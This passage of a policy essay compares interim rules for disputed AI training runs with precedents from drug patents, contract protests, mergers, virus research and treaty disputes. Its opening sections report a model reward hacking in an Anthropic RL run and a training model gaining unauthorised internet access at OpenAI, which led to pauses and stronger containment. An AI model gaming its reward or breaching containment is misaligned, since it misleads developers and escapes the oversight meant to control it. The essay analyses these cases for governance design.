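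The same post describes two earlier interventions. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in an RL run, where the model was finding ways to score well without doing the task. Engineers went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the environments and resumed, losing three days of training. Continuing training by default during a dispute relies on being able to roll back like this. The rollback worked partly because staff noticed the problem within days, and they knew what to fix because they remembered what had happened in the discarded training.

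In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month. Staff flagged over 10% of them as faulty, and each had to pass a new review before returning to training. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work. The conditions for ending both measures were clear from the start.

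OpenAI's improvements after the July attack did not prevent another breach. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and having testers attack the system again. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, this time with no internet access for frontier training.

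This pause was closer to a full interim halt than the Astra freeze, and it also stopped evaluation. Stopping evaluation would be a serious mistake in most threshold disputes, because the arbiters need test results, but in this case a test environment was part of the hazard. OpenAI needed to know whether its containment worked, and people can test that by attacking the containment system without running the disputed model inside it. If a breach and a threshold dispute happened together, the joint laboratory would need a separate, better-protected site where its panel could keep testing.

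OpenAI decided for itself that it had met its condition for resuming. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks after the restart, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This is a good reason to have outside testers examine the system before the restart rather than after, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because determined testers will find something in almost any large system.

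During this pause, OpenAI also proposed a stricter default in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and a run without adequate documentation would stop even if nobody had raised an alarm. OpenAI was still working on the details and described a full safety case as a goal.

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei stresses that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision. The delay was the kind of early action that Roon had asked for. It was also easier to take because the run hadn't started, so there was no half-trained model to argue about. Lotz (2026) reports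 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

The six weeks are a minimum, and Anthropic would decide when it had reached the higher standard. The delay did not apply to reinforcement learning on existing models.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who decided | What stopped | How long | How it ended |
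|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Nothing | No pause | Release with extra safeguards |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI | Nothing | No pause | Release went ahead despite the objection |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government | Access to both models | 18 days until the government lifted the controls | Settlement |
| OpenAI's RL, July 2026 | OpenAI | RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Training resumed with stronger containment |
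| Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI | Work below the new security standard, and the largest RL run | 21 days from the finding to the large run's restart | Critical designation, with safeguards that OpenAI judged adequate |
| Anthropic's RL, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments and some cyber tests | Several weeks | Most work resumed with new monitoring |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool-based use of the most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
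| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Anthropic | The start of the next model's pretraining | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December |

Most of the pauses that have ended took two or three weeks, so the joint laboratory's 90 days seems generous. At the rates of progress discussed earlier, a three-week pause also gives models elsewhere much less time to improve than a 90-day pause would. But these pauses had advantages that a contested one would lack. The companies could fix the immediate problem by building better containment or monitoring, they lost money or time every day they were paused, and they needed nobody's permission to resume.

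A developer that judges itself has no reason to prolong its own pause. The risk is that it will resume too soon or define the pause so narrowly that it gives up little. In a dispute between states, one state might stall because it gains while the other's laboratory is idle. Nobody could do this during OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary pauses, so they provide very little evidence about whether the delay incentives in the bargaining examples are realistic.

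Only the Fable and GPT-5.3-Codex cases had a clear opponent, and neither reached a neutral arbiter. The opponent in the Fable case could stop the release outright, while the one in the GPT-5.3-Codex case had no power to stop anything. The Fable case suggests that an immediate order can push a company to cooperate quickly, but a single case can't show whether the company would have moved more slowly if access had continued during the talks.

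It is also hard to judge from these cases how far a pause sets a laboratory back against its competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both had some reinforcement learning on hold in August, so neither paused while the other trained at full capacity. A 90-day pause by only one of them would have been a much better test of the fear that a laboratory that stops training falls permanently behind.

Other cases may be unknown outside the companies. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback and April freeze only at the end of August, when it explained how it had responded to the summer's incidents. A company that kept training after an ambiguous test result would have had even less reason to disclose that.

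## Domestic regulation: what automatic halts and continuations have done

Unlike the voluntary pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, halts in other industries often involve an opponent who gains from delay. Regulators in those industries have had to decide whether a company may sell a drug, start a contract or complete a merger while someone disputes its right to do so. Researchers have measured how the parties responded to some of these rules.

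| Matter in dispute | During the dispute | Time limit | If the limit passes | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generic drug that may infringe a patent | The drug can't get final approval | 30 months | Approval can go ahead | The maker of the original drug |
| The award of a US government contract | The winner can't start work | 100 days | The halt continues until the case closes | Sometimes the previous contractor |
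| Makena, a drug that failed a follow-up trial | Sales continue | None | Not applicable | The drug's maker |
| A merger under EU review | The companies can't combine | 25 working days, or 90 to 125 for an in-depth review | The merger can go ahead | Sometimes the companies' rivals |
| Risky experiments on viruses | The experiments or their funding stop | 60 days in 2012, none in 2014 | No rule | Nobody obvious |

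### Generic drugs: a halt that companies could repeat

A company that wants to sell a cheap copy of a drug before the patents expire has to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) why the patents shouldn't stop it. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, the maker of the original then has 45 days to sue. If it does, the FDA can't approve the copy until a court rules for the generic company, the patents expire or 30 months pass, whichever comes first. The original maker gets this halt just by suing, whereas to get a preliminary injunction it would have to persuade a judge that it was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm.

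The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, studied how companies used the rule from 1992 through 2000. Original makers sued the first generic applicant over 72% of the drugs studied, according to FTC (2002) testimony to Congress. Generic companies won 73% of the cases that courts decided. A good number of the halts were clearly mistaken, though not necessarily 73% of them, because many suits settled.

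A single halt still did little damage. The FTC's *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* (2002) found that the FDA needed more than 25 months on average to approve a generic drug even when nobody sued. District courts took about as long to rule. Most of the 30-month halt therefore overlapped with work that had to happen anyway. A halt in AI training would similarly do little damage if the laboratory had to stop for a security upgrade in the same weeks.

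Repeated halts caused the trouble. If the original maker obtained another patent and listed it with the FDA after the generic company had applied, it could sue again and get another 30-month halt. Companies did this for 8 of the 104 drugs in the study, 6 of them after 1998. The extra halts delayed approval by 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the later patents in 4 of the 8 cases, and the generic company had won all 4.

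The antidepressant Paxil was the most striking example. After the generic company Apotex applied to sell a copy in March 1998, the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, listed nine more patents and sued over four of them. Together with the original suit, these claims triggered five overlapping halts, which blocked approval for about 65 months instead of 30. Paxil had annual sales of more than $1 billion, so the delay was worth almost any legal costs to GlaxoSmithKline.

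Nobody was checking whether the patents on the list belonged there. The FDA said it had neither the staff nor the expertise to do so, and courts had held that generic companies couldn't sue to have a patent removed. The party that gained from the halt could therefore trigger it repeatedly without showing anyone that it had a case.

The FTC recommended keeping the automatic halt but allowing only one per drug for each generic application. Congress did essentially this in 2003 by limiting the halt to patents listed before the generic company applied. It also let a generic company that had been sued ask the court to correct the list. Original makers could still sue over patents listed later, but they needed a court injunction to stop the generic drug. This is about the best precedent available for giving each AI model and its descendants a single clock.

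It is harder to say how much the 2003 limit achieved. *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, a systematic review, describes research on the rule changes of 1998 to 2003. After the changes, generic companies challenged more patents on top-selling drugs, and the original makers had the market to themselves for slightly less time. But in 1998 the FDA had also made it easier for the first challenger to win six months as the only generic seller, a strong reason to challenge a patent. The research doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the 2003 limit.

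The FTC also found that the parties could profit together from delay. It charged that the drug company Abbott had paid a generic company, Geneva, about $4.5 million a month to keep its versions of Abbott's drug Hytrin off the market during their lawsuit. Abbott expected Geneva's entry to reduce its sales by over $185 million in the first six months, or about $31 million a month, which was far more than the payments. Patients and insurers, who had no part in the agreement, paid higher prices as a result. In the bargaining example, a side payment got D to stop training early, but one of the four states could just as easily pay another to keep a dispute going at the expense of the other two. The arbiters should have to approve any deal that applies before the ruling. The FTC's settlement with Abbott and Geneva similarly required a court's approval for such payments during a patent case.

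Generic companies could start selling once the 30 months were over and the FDA had approved their drug, but most waited until a district court had ruled for them. A company that sells before the ruling and then loses in court can owe very large damages. A developer that faced heavy liability for a wrong decision might likewise leave its run stopped on day 91, even if the expiry rule let it resume.

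The drug record is an excellent guide to how people use an automatic halt, but a poor guide to whether AI needs one, because the main harm from wrongly letting a generic drug onto the market is lost profit, which a court can usually order the losing party to repay.

### Government contracts: 100 days and a neutral judge

A company that loses a competition for a US government contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress. If it protests within a few days of the award or of the contracting agency's explanation, the agency must suspend the contract until GAO closes the case, which the law gives GAO 100 days to do. A senior official at the agency can override the halt, but must explain in writing why urgent circumstances or the government's best interests require it.

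GAO's process is the closest domestic match to the joint laboratory's procedure. It has a neutral specialist, a deadline near 90 days and a halt that starts automatically. The main difference is that GAO mostly reviews documents the agency already holds, whereas arbiters in a threshold dispute may need somebody to build a new test.

The deadline works. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, GAO told Congress that it had decided every protest on time. It did so partly by extending the deadlines in 249 open cases by up to 43 days, because a lapse in government funding had closed the office for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. A contract could therefore have stayed on hold for as long as 143 days. The four states should decide in advance what happens if the arbiters can't work, particularly if the states pay for them. Otherwise a state that likes the current default could extend it by withholding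 its contribution.

In fiscal 2025, companies filed 1,688 cases. GAO ruled on the merits of 380 protests and upheld 53 (14%), according to Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025). But protesters got some form of relief in 52% of cases, mostly because agencies corrected their own mistakes before GAO ruled. A low win rate at the final ruling is therefore weak evidence that protests are frivolous. The same would be true of objections to threshold findings if testers tended to withdraw bad findings early.

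Agencies have a good reason to settle quickly. An agency must send GAO its full response within 30 days, and if it fixes the problem before then, it usually doesn't have to repay the protester's costs. *Assessing Bid Protests of U.S. Department of Defense Procurements* (Arena, Persons and colleagues, 2018), a study Congress ordered from the research organisation RAND, found that almost all such corrections came within 40 days. Half of all protests over defence contracts ended within 30 days and 70% within 60.

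Cases that needed a ruling took nearly the full time, usually 90 to 100 days, so Arena and colleagues warned against a proposal to cut the limit to 65 days. The joint laboratory could copy the early exit instead of shortening the deadline. For example, its testing panel could withdraw a doubtful finding without penalty in the first 30 days, but would have to pay D's costs if it kept the finding and later lost the dispute.

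#### Do incumbents protest to keep the work?

The contractor that already does the work, known as the incumbent, may gain from a halt. If it loses the competition for the next contract and protests, the agency often still needs the work done and may extend the incumbent's old contract or give it a temporary "bridge" contract. Defense Department officials told RAND researchers they thought incumbents protested for this reason. The trade press has reported the same suspicion, though Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) adds "whether true or not".

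RAND tried to find out by matching 476 protest actions from fiscal 2015 and 2016 with a commercial database of contracts.

| | All protests in the sample | Protests over task orders |
|---|---|---|
| Share filed by incumbents | 23% | 37% |

Incumbents who protested over task orders (orders for specific work under an existing umbrella contract) got relief 71% of the time, compared with 42% for other protesters. In the remaining protests the gap was small, at 47% to 41%. Incumbents would be expected to do badly if they were protesting only to gain time. Extensions and bridge contracts occurred in about 13% of the procurements that RAND could check, and were no more common when the protester was the incumbent.

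Incumbents do seem to protest more where a bridge contract might be valuable, and their protests also tend to have merit. An incumbent knows the job and can spot mistakes in the agency's evaluation, and the prospect of a bridge contract gives it an extra reason to bring a case that another company might not. An agency in a hurry may also concede to a weak protest just to end the halt, and RAND's figures would count that as relief. The sample wasn't random and leaned towards large contracts, so Arena and colleagues advise caution with all of these numbers.

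The delay from a protest can also last longer than the 100 days GAO has to rule. In the 73 procurements where RAND could measure a delay, the median was five months. These were probably among the worse cases, since procurements with no visible delay were excluded. Still, a ruling doesn't restart a contract if the agency first has to evaluate the bids again, and a ruling against the panel wouldn't immediately restart a training run either.

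Protests are also rare. Companies challenged fewer than 0.3% of defence contracts in the years that RAND studied, although the number of protests roughly doubled between 2008 and 2016. GAO's caseload has since fallen 39% from its 2016 peak, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. An automatic halt doesn't necessarily lead to many objections, at least when the halt is short and most losing bidders have nothing to gain from it.

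#### The 5% penalty

Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contract Protest Overhaul Pushed Even as Challenges Drop* reports that the Defense Department wanted the power to take back profit from an incumbent whose protest GAO dismissed as baseless. A December 2025 law required the department to write rules for withholding up to 5% of what it pays an incumbent for work during the protest. The incumbent loses the money if GAO dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis.

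The 5% penalty is a share of payments, so a contractor that keeps 10% of its payments as profit would lose half its profit from the delay. Like the daily forfeit in the bargaining example, the penalty grows with each day of extra work. Its weakness is that it does not apply to an incumbent with a poor but arguable case, and delay is probably most tempting in those cases. As Pillsbury notes, the proposed text also left out protests in the Court of Federal Claims, so an incumbent could go there instead.

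GAO had opposed a broader plan to shift costs according to fixed benchmarks, arguing that it would distribute them unfairly. The worry is reasonable for AI too, since heavy penalties can deter honest objections.

#### A contract that kept running

Not every protest triggers the halt, and one Air Force case shows what can happen when work continues. The Air Force let the winning company work throughout the protest. The protester won, and GAO recommended that the Air Force reevaluate the proposals or change the terms of the competition. The Air Force replied that this would now cause extra costs and unacceptable delays, and offered to pay the protester's expenses instead. GAO dismissed the request because it came too late, but the Air Force said it still didn't intend to carry out the recommendation in full.

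The Air Force had let the work go on, which created much of the disruption it complained about. A laboratory under a continue default could easily do the same. By day 90 it might have trained two more models on the disputed checkpoint's outputs and built its research schedule around them, and it could then truthfully tell the arbiters that stopping had become too expensive.

### Makena: sales continue until the last appeal

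The FDA can approve a drug on promising early evidence if the maker promises a further trial to confirm that it works. It approved Makena this way in 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth. In 2019, the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing the approval. The maker asked for a hearing, as the law allowed, and sales continued in the meantime.

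The hearing took place two years later. Both sides could then submit further arguments until 6 March 2023, according to the presiding officer's report for the FDA. The agency's two most senior decision-makers withdrew approval of Makena and its eight approved generic versions on 6 April (FDA, 2023), about 31 days after the file was complete. The whole process took two and a half years from the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*), and most of that time passed before the hearing.

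A deadline for the ruling alone would therefore have done very little. The joint laboratory also needs a deadline for each earlier step, especially the arbiters' first hearing.

The dispute was a lot like D's. The maker, Covis Pharma, did not deny the trial's result but argued that it might not apply to the American women taking the drug, because the trial had mostly recruited women outside the United States, who were at lower risk. Another trial could in principle have answered this, but it would have taken years, and Covis would have been selling the drug throughout.

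Meanwhile, pregnant women were taking a drug with no proven benefit and some known risks, including blood clots, allergic reactions and depression. If a drug poses an imminent hazard, the health secretary can suspend it at once and hold the hearing afterwards, but a drug that merely doesn't work is hard to fit into that category.

Makena was also unusual because, as Fortune (2023) reported, it was the first drug of its kind that the FDA had to force off the market. In every earlier case, the maker withdrew the drug once the FDA had made its intentions clear. Contemporary Pediatrics notes that Covis announced a voluntary withdrawal in March 2023, but by then the hearing was over and the company had little left to gain. Letting a company continue during a dispute doesn't always produce a long fight, because many companies would rather keep the regulator's goodwill, but the rule also has to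 work when a company doesn't put that goodwill first.

Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, two months after the hearing. The FDA can now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approving a drug, and makers must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. Congress also replaced the formal hearing with an explanation to the maker, a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal, all before a withdrawal. The public can comment, and the maker can ask for an advisory committee if none has yet considered the question.

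The reform kept continuation as the default, so drugs stay on sale during a dispute, and there is still no overall deadline. Congress instead tried to shorten disputes and have better evidence ready when they start. States that want training to continue by default could do the same by building the follow-up tests before the run begins.

The comparison breaks down because an AI model may improve throughout the dispute, and a copy of its weights can survive any order to withdraw it. Makena didn't become more potent during its dispute, and doctors could stop prescribing it the same day the FDA withdrew it. Its harm accrued at a fairly steady rate, like the risk from the bear in Illinois.

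### EU mergers: when the regulator's silence means yes

Large companies that want to merge in the European Union must notify the European Commission and wait for approval. If they complete the deal early, the Commission can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover. The first stage of the review lasts 25 working days, or 35 if the companies offer concessions or a member state asks to take over the case. If serious doubts remain, the Commission opens an in-depth review of 90 working days. Concessions can add 15 working days, and an extension the companies request or agree to can add up to 20 more.

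A merger counts as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. Such approvals are extremely rare because officials plan their work around the date, and a Commission that is running out of time can still prohibit the merger. Companies agree to extensions they could refuse because insisting on a quick decision may lead to a prohibition.

If a company stalls by not supplying information that officials have requested, the Commission can adopt a formal decision demanding it, and the Commission's deadline is suspended until the information arrives. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could use a provision like this.

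Stopping the clock can also help the regulator. Officials who need more time can stop it by asking for more documents than anyone could produce by the date they set. The clock also starts only when the companies have filed a complete notification, so in difficult cases they usually spend months discussing drafts with officials first, which makes the official timetable look much shorter than the real one. This is another reason to start the joint laboratory's 90 days on the date of the finding.

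Illumina's purchase of Grail shows the risk of both kinds of mistake. Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, completed its takeover of Grail, a developer of cancer blood tests, in 2021 while the European Commission was still reviewing it. The Commission fined Illumina €432 million and ordered it to undo the deal. Illumina, also under pressure from American regulators, spun Grail off in June 2024. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission had no authority to review the merger. The Commission withdrew its decisions and the fine, but the companies remained separate.

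Merger review resembles a threshold dispute in that the regulator has to predict a harm, the companies hold most of the evidence, and the experts often disagree. But little changes until the companies complete a merger, and a regulator that wrongly clears one can hope to limit the damage later. A rule that lets a possibly dangerous model resume training because somebody missed a deadline is much harder to defend. It would be more sensible to borrow the Commission's deadlines and its power to stop the clock, but have a partial freeze take effect if a deadline passes without a decision.

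### Virus research: pauses with no agreed ending

In 2011 two research groups created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared an accident, or that somebody would use the published methods to make a weapon. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments to give governments time to discuss them.

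The pause lasted about a year. Nobody had specified what had to happen before the work could resume, or who would decide. Discussions were still going on at day 60, so the pause continued. In January 2013 the researchers announced that it was over, except in countries such as the United States that were still working out their rules.

Nobody obviously profited from the delay. The researchers who had stopped were the ones losing time, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in 2026, yet they waited six times as long as they had planned. Interim measures can drag on because someone benefits from delay, but the lack of a decision procedure can also be enough.

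The pause also did not cover publication, which, unlike a halt to experiments, could not be reversed later. Both groups published their methods in the spring and summer of 2012, after a US advisory board reversed its earlier objection.

The government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that make a virus more dangerous or more contagious. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to have this effect on the viruses that cause flu, SARS and MERS, and was to last until the government had adopted a new policy.

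The advisory board delivered its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, lifted the pause only in December 2017, when the health department had its own review procedure ready. The pause lasted 38 months, 19 of them after the board had finished, and nobody had a deadline for turning the board's advice into policy.

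The pause was more bearable because the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then the NIH's director, said the pause had stopped 21 projects. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work was both safety work and literally gain of function, because researchers were adapting the virus to mice so that they could test drugs and vaccines on them.

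An exemption rate of almost half is hard to interpret. The original definition may have been too broad, since a rule about what one can "reasonably expect" covers many doubtful cases, as "cannot rule out" does for AI models. The agency may also have been too generous to scientists it had chosen to fund, and an outside body would have been a more convincing judge. But without exemptions, the pause would have blocked research on treatments for a disease that was killing people at the time.

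Of the five records, the virus pauses are the closest to AI in the harm people feared, a low-probability and irreversible catastrophe, but AI changes much faster. Flu virus research changed little between 2014 and 2017, so the new policy still fitted the work it governed. At the 120-day doubling time used earlier, the best AI models' time horizons would grow about 800-fold in 38 months if the trend held for that long. If one laboratory halted until governments agreed on a policy, the resulting rules could easily be for a kind of model that nobody was building any more.

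## Disputes between states: interim rules in trade, arms control and the law of the sea

In the domestic cases, a regulator could make the losing side obey. The FDA could take Makena off the market, and the European Commission could fine Illumina. Nobody has that power over the four states that own the joint laboratory. If D loses before the arbiters and keeps training, A, B and C can protest, retaliate or withdraw their money, but no court can send officers to switch off the chips. Governments have had the same difficulty for decades in disputes over tariffs, missiles and fishing, and they have tried several defaults for what happens while a dispute is pending.

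### An appeal that nobody can hear

When one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel of experts decides the case. Its ruling normally becomes binding, because members can reject it only if all of them, including the winner, agree. But either side can first appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and the ruling has no force until the appeal is over.

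The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case. WTO members appoint them by consensus, so a single government can block an appointment, and the United States has blocked every one since 2017. By 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a case, and the last one's term ended a year later. A government that loses can still "appeal into the void", as diplomats call it, and so suspend the ruling indefinitely.

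The European Parliament (2026) counted 34 pending appeals from 2018 to 2025, including some that governments filed while the WTO Appellate Body was still working. The United States had filed nine, India six and the European Union five. The United States filed another in February 2026, which brings the total to 35 if no government has withdrawn an appeal since.

*Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) describes that last case. In March 2024, China complained about American tax credits that paid a bonus to renewable energy projects for using American steel, iron and components. The United States did not contest that the credits broke the rules. Its only defence was an exception for measures that protect public morals. That was hard to reconcile with a scheme that still gave the basic credit to projects using foreign steel. The panel rejected the defence on 30 January 2026, and the United States appealed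 24 days later.

In the bargaining example, State D similarly gained most from delay when its case was weakest. A government that loses at the WTO generally has to change its policy but doesn't have to pay for the harm done in the meantime, so it benefits from every day without a binding ruling. Naidu quotes the scholar Todd Tucker, who thought a defence based on conserving natural resources would have been more plausible. But as Naidu observes, a government that can keep a measure indefinitely has little need for a good legal defence.

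Not every government uses this escape. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, catalogued disputes from 2020 to 2022 and found that some parties appealed into the void, some went to arbitration and others gave up their appeals. Australia, for example, accepted a ruling on copy paper, and the United States accepted one on Spanish olives. Before 1995, a losing government could veto the ruling against it, but the European Parliament notes that the major trading powers behaved responsibly because they wanted cooperation to continue. Members of a joint laboratory would have the same reason for restraint, though it might not be enough in a dispute with higher stakes.

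#### Why the judges disappeared

One of Washington's original complaints was that the Appellate Body took much longer than the 90 days its rules allowed. The rules set no consequence for a late ruling, so the limit was only a target. The complaint about delay contributed to a system in which appeals never end.

More seriously, the United States argues that the judges went beyond their mandate and invented obligations that members had never accepted. According to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), the United States had listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. In November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats, and the United States again refused.

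Whether or not the American criticism is fair, a state that thinks the arbiters exceed their powers will look for a way to stop them. If the four states appoint arbiters by unanimous agreement, D can stop them by withholding its consent. The states could instead keep each arbiter in office until a successor arrives, and have an outsider fill any seat that stays empty for 30 days. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also provides for outside appointments. When China refused to take part in a case the Philippines brought in 2013, the president of the convention's tribunal in Hamburg chose an arbitrator on China's behalf. The arbitrators ruled in 2016, but China rejected their award. An outside appointer can therefore get the states a ruling, but can't make them comply with it.

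The states would also need a legitimate way to correct the arbiters, such as a joint statement of what "hardened" means. The statement would apply only to future disputes, because otherwise the side losing a pending case would have a strong reason to demand one.

#### The workaround

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, or MPIA. As Pauwelyn (2023) explains in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*, they committed in advance not to appeal to the defunct Appellate Body in disputes with each other. If one of them wants to contest a panel's decision, the panel suspends its work before formally issuing the report, and three arbitrators hear the appeal. The arbitrators normally have 90 days to issue their award, which is final.

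The arrangement covered 61 WTO members and 60% of world trade by April 2026, according to the European Union's *EU STATEMENTS AS DELIVERED AT THE REGULAR DSB MEETING* (2026). It has stopped its members from blocking rulings in disputes with each other by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. But the arbitrators had acted only three times, in two disputes, when the European Parliament assessed the arrangement's record and called it sobering. That seems a bit harsh, because the parties in three other disputes settled after the panel's ruling, and the prospect of a binding appeal may have encouraged them to.

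The greater weakness is that the governments with most to gain from appeals into the void can stay out. The United States and India, which have filed the most such appeals, are not members, and neither is Indonesia. The European Union's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING* (2026) complains that Indonesia repeatedly turned down offers of arbitration and then blocked a ruling on its raw materials by appealing into the void. The European Union later filed two such appeals against Indonesia.

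A law the EU adopted in 2021 also lets it withdraw trade benefits from a country that blocks a ruling in this way. The EU considered using the law against Indonesia but held back. According to the European Parliament's study, the law could become an empty threat. It would be safer for the joint laboratory to get each state's consent to binding arbitration at the founding, when none of them knows which side of a dispute it will be on, because D is unlikely to consent after the panel has reported.

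### Five years of a disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had violated the treaty by testing a cruise missile of this kind, which Russia denied. The treaty had no interim rule for a disputed missile, so Russia could continue its work on the missile during the dispute.

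The two countries could discuss compliance in a Special Verification Commission, but it had no neutral member and could not decide anything unless both agreed. It met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute. By early 2017 American officials were reporting that Russia had begun to deploy the missile. The United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, both sides suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

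The treaty let a country test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American intelligence officials later said they thought Russia had used this exception, firing the missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher and then a shorter distance from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. A laboratory could similarly train one model to find software flaws and another to act independently for long periods, neither of which crosses a threshold alone, and then combine the methods, so the arbiters should be able to consider related models together.

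Secrecy also made the argument harder to resolve. Washington did not publicly identify the missile until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources, and Moscow complained that the accusation lacked specifics. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and gave the missile's maximum range as 480 km. American officials replied that nobody could determine a missile's range from a stationary display. Russia also made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

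The dispute lasted five years, and in that time one side completed most of what the other wanted to prevent. This is a fairly strong warning against letting the disputed activity continue with no deadline and no neutral judge. It is weaker evidence for an interim halt, because nobody could have enforced one on Russian missile units. Outsiders could not have confirmed that the deployment had stopped either, since the treaty's regular inspections had ended in 2001. A halt at the joint laboratory would be much easier to confirm if all four states have staff in the building with access to the logs.

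Washington's most powerful remedy was to leave the treaty, but that also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. The United States used its own freedom to test a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days after the treaty ended. A and B might likewise respond to a deadlock by leaving the joint project and training their own models. D's run would then be only one of several, each outside the other parties' control.

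### Sanctions that return by themselves

The UN Security Council normally needs nine of its 15 votes to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. If the Council can't agree, it imposes no sanctions on the accused country. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted in 2015 to support the nuclear deal with Iran, reversed this default.

The resolution lifted earlier UN sanctions but allowed any state participating in the deal to complain of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, because the vote would be on continuing the relief, and France, Britain or the United States could veto that resolution.

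The United States tried to use this rule in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's 15 members disagreed, the Council took no vote, and only the United States considered the sanctions restored. The automatic rule failed at its first use because its drafters had not made clear whether a state that had left the deal could still trigger it.

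France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, complained on 28 August 2025. The deal limited enrichment to 3.67%, and by then Iran had accumulated more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The Europeans offered to postpone the deadline if Iran gave inspectors full access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran reached an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, but the Europeans did not think it went far enough.

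| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The Europeans complain, starting the 30 days |
| 19 September | A resolution to continue the relief fails, with 4 votes for, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese proposal for six more months fails by the same margin |
| 28 September, 00:00 GMT | The UN sanctions return |

The default almost certainly changed the outcome. Nine members opposed further relief. That would have been just enough votes to impose new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. Under Resolution 2231, Russia and China instead needed nine votes to continue the relief, and they had four.

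Iran, Russia and China deny that the sanctions validly returned. They argue that the Europeans broke their own promises under the deal and skipped its dispute procedure. The deal gave a joint commission 15 days to resolve a complaint, followed by further short steps, with longer periods if everyone agreed. The Europeans started this procedure in January 2020, but the EU official in charge extended the first step without setting a new deadline, and the participants never finished the procedure. The Europeans say they tried in good faith to use it. On 18 October 2025, the resolution's original end date, Iran, Russia and China declared that all its restrictions had expired. By then, the European Union and Britain had restored their own sanctions.

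An automatic rule can therefore change the legal position without changing what everybody does. Sanctions on Iran need many governments to enforce them, including Russia and China, which are important trading partners. A training halt needs control of the machines, so if D hosts the joint laboratory's data centre, it can declare the halt invalid and leave the power on. The states could reduce this danger by splitting the key that unlocks the weights among themselves, or by putting the chips somewhere none of them controls alone. They should also specify who can trigger the halt and which steps have to come first, because if either is unclear, the losing side has a respectable reason to ignore the halt.

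The power to restore the sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025, and the Europeans would lose it unless they complained at least 30 days earlier. They also had reason to act before October, when Russia would chair the Council. This made it hard to wait and see whether talks would succeed. Much of the diplomacy took place close to the deadline, as in the bargaining experiments.

A joint laboratory could avoid the problem by letting a state that is negotiating in good faith extend its right to object by 30 days at a time.

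### Voting rules as defaults

The effect of Resolution 2231 depended on the question put to the Security Council. Some treaties use the choice of question in the same way, and the number of votes required can matter as much.

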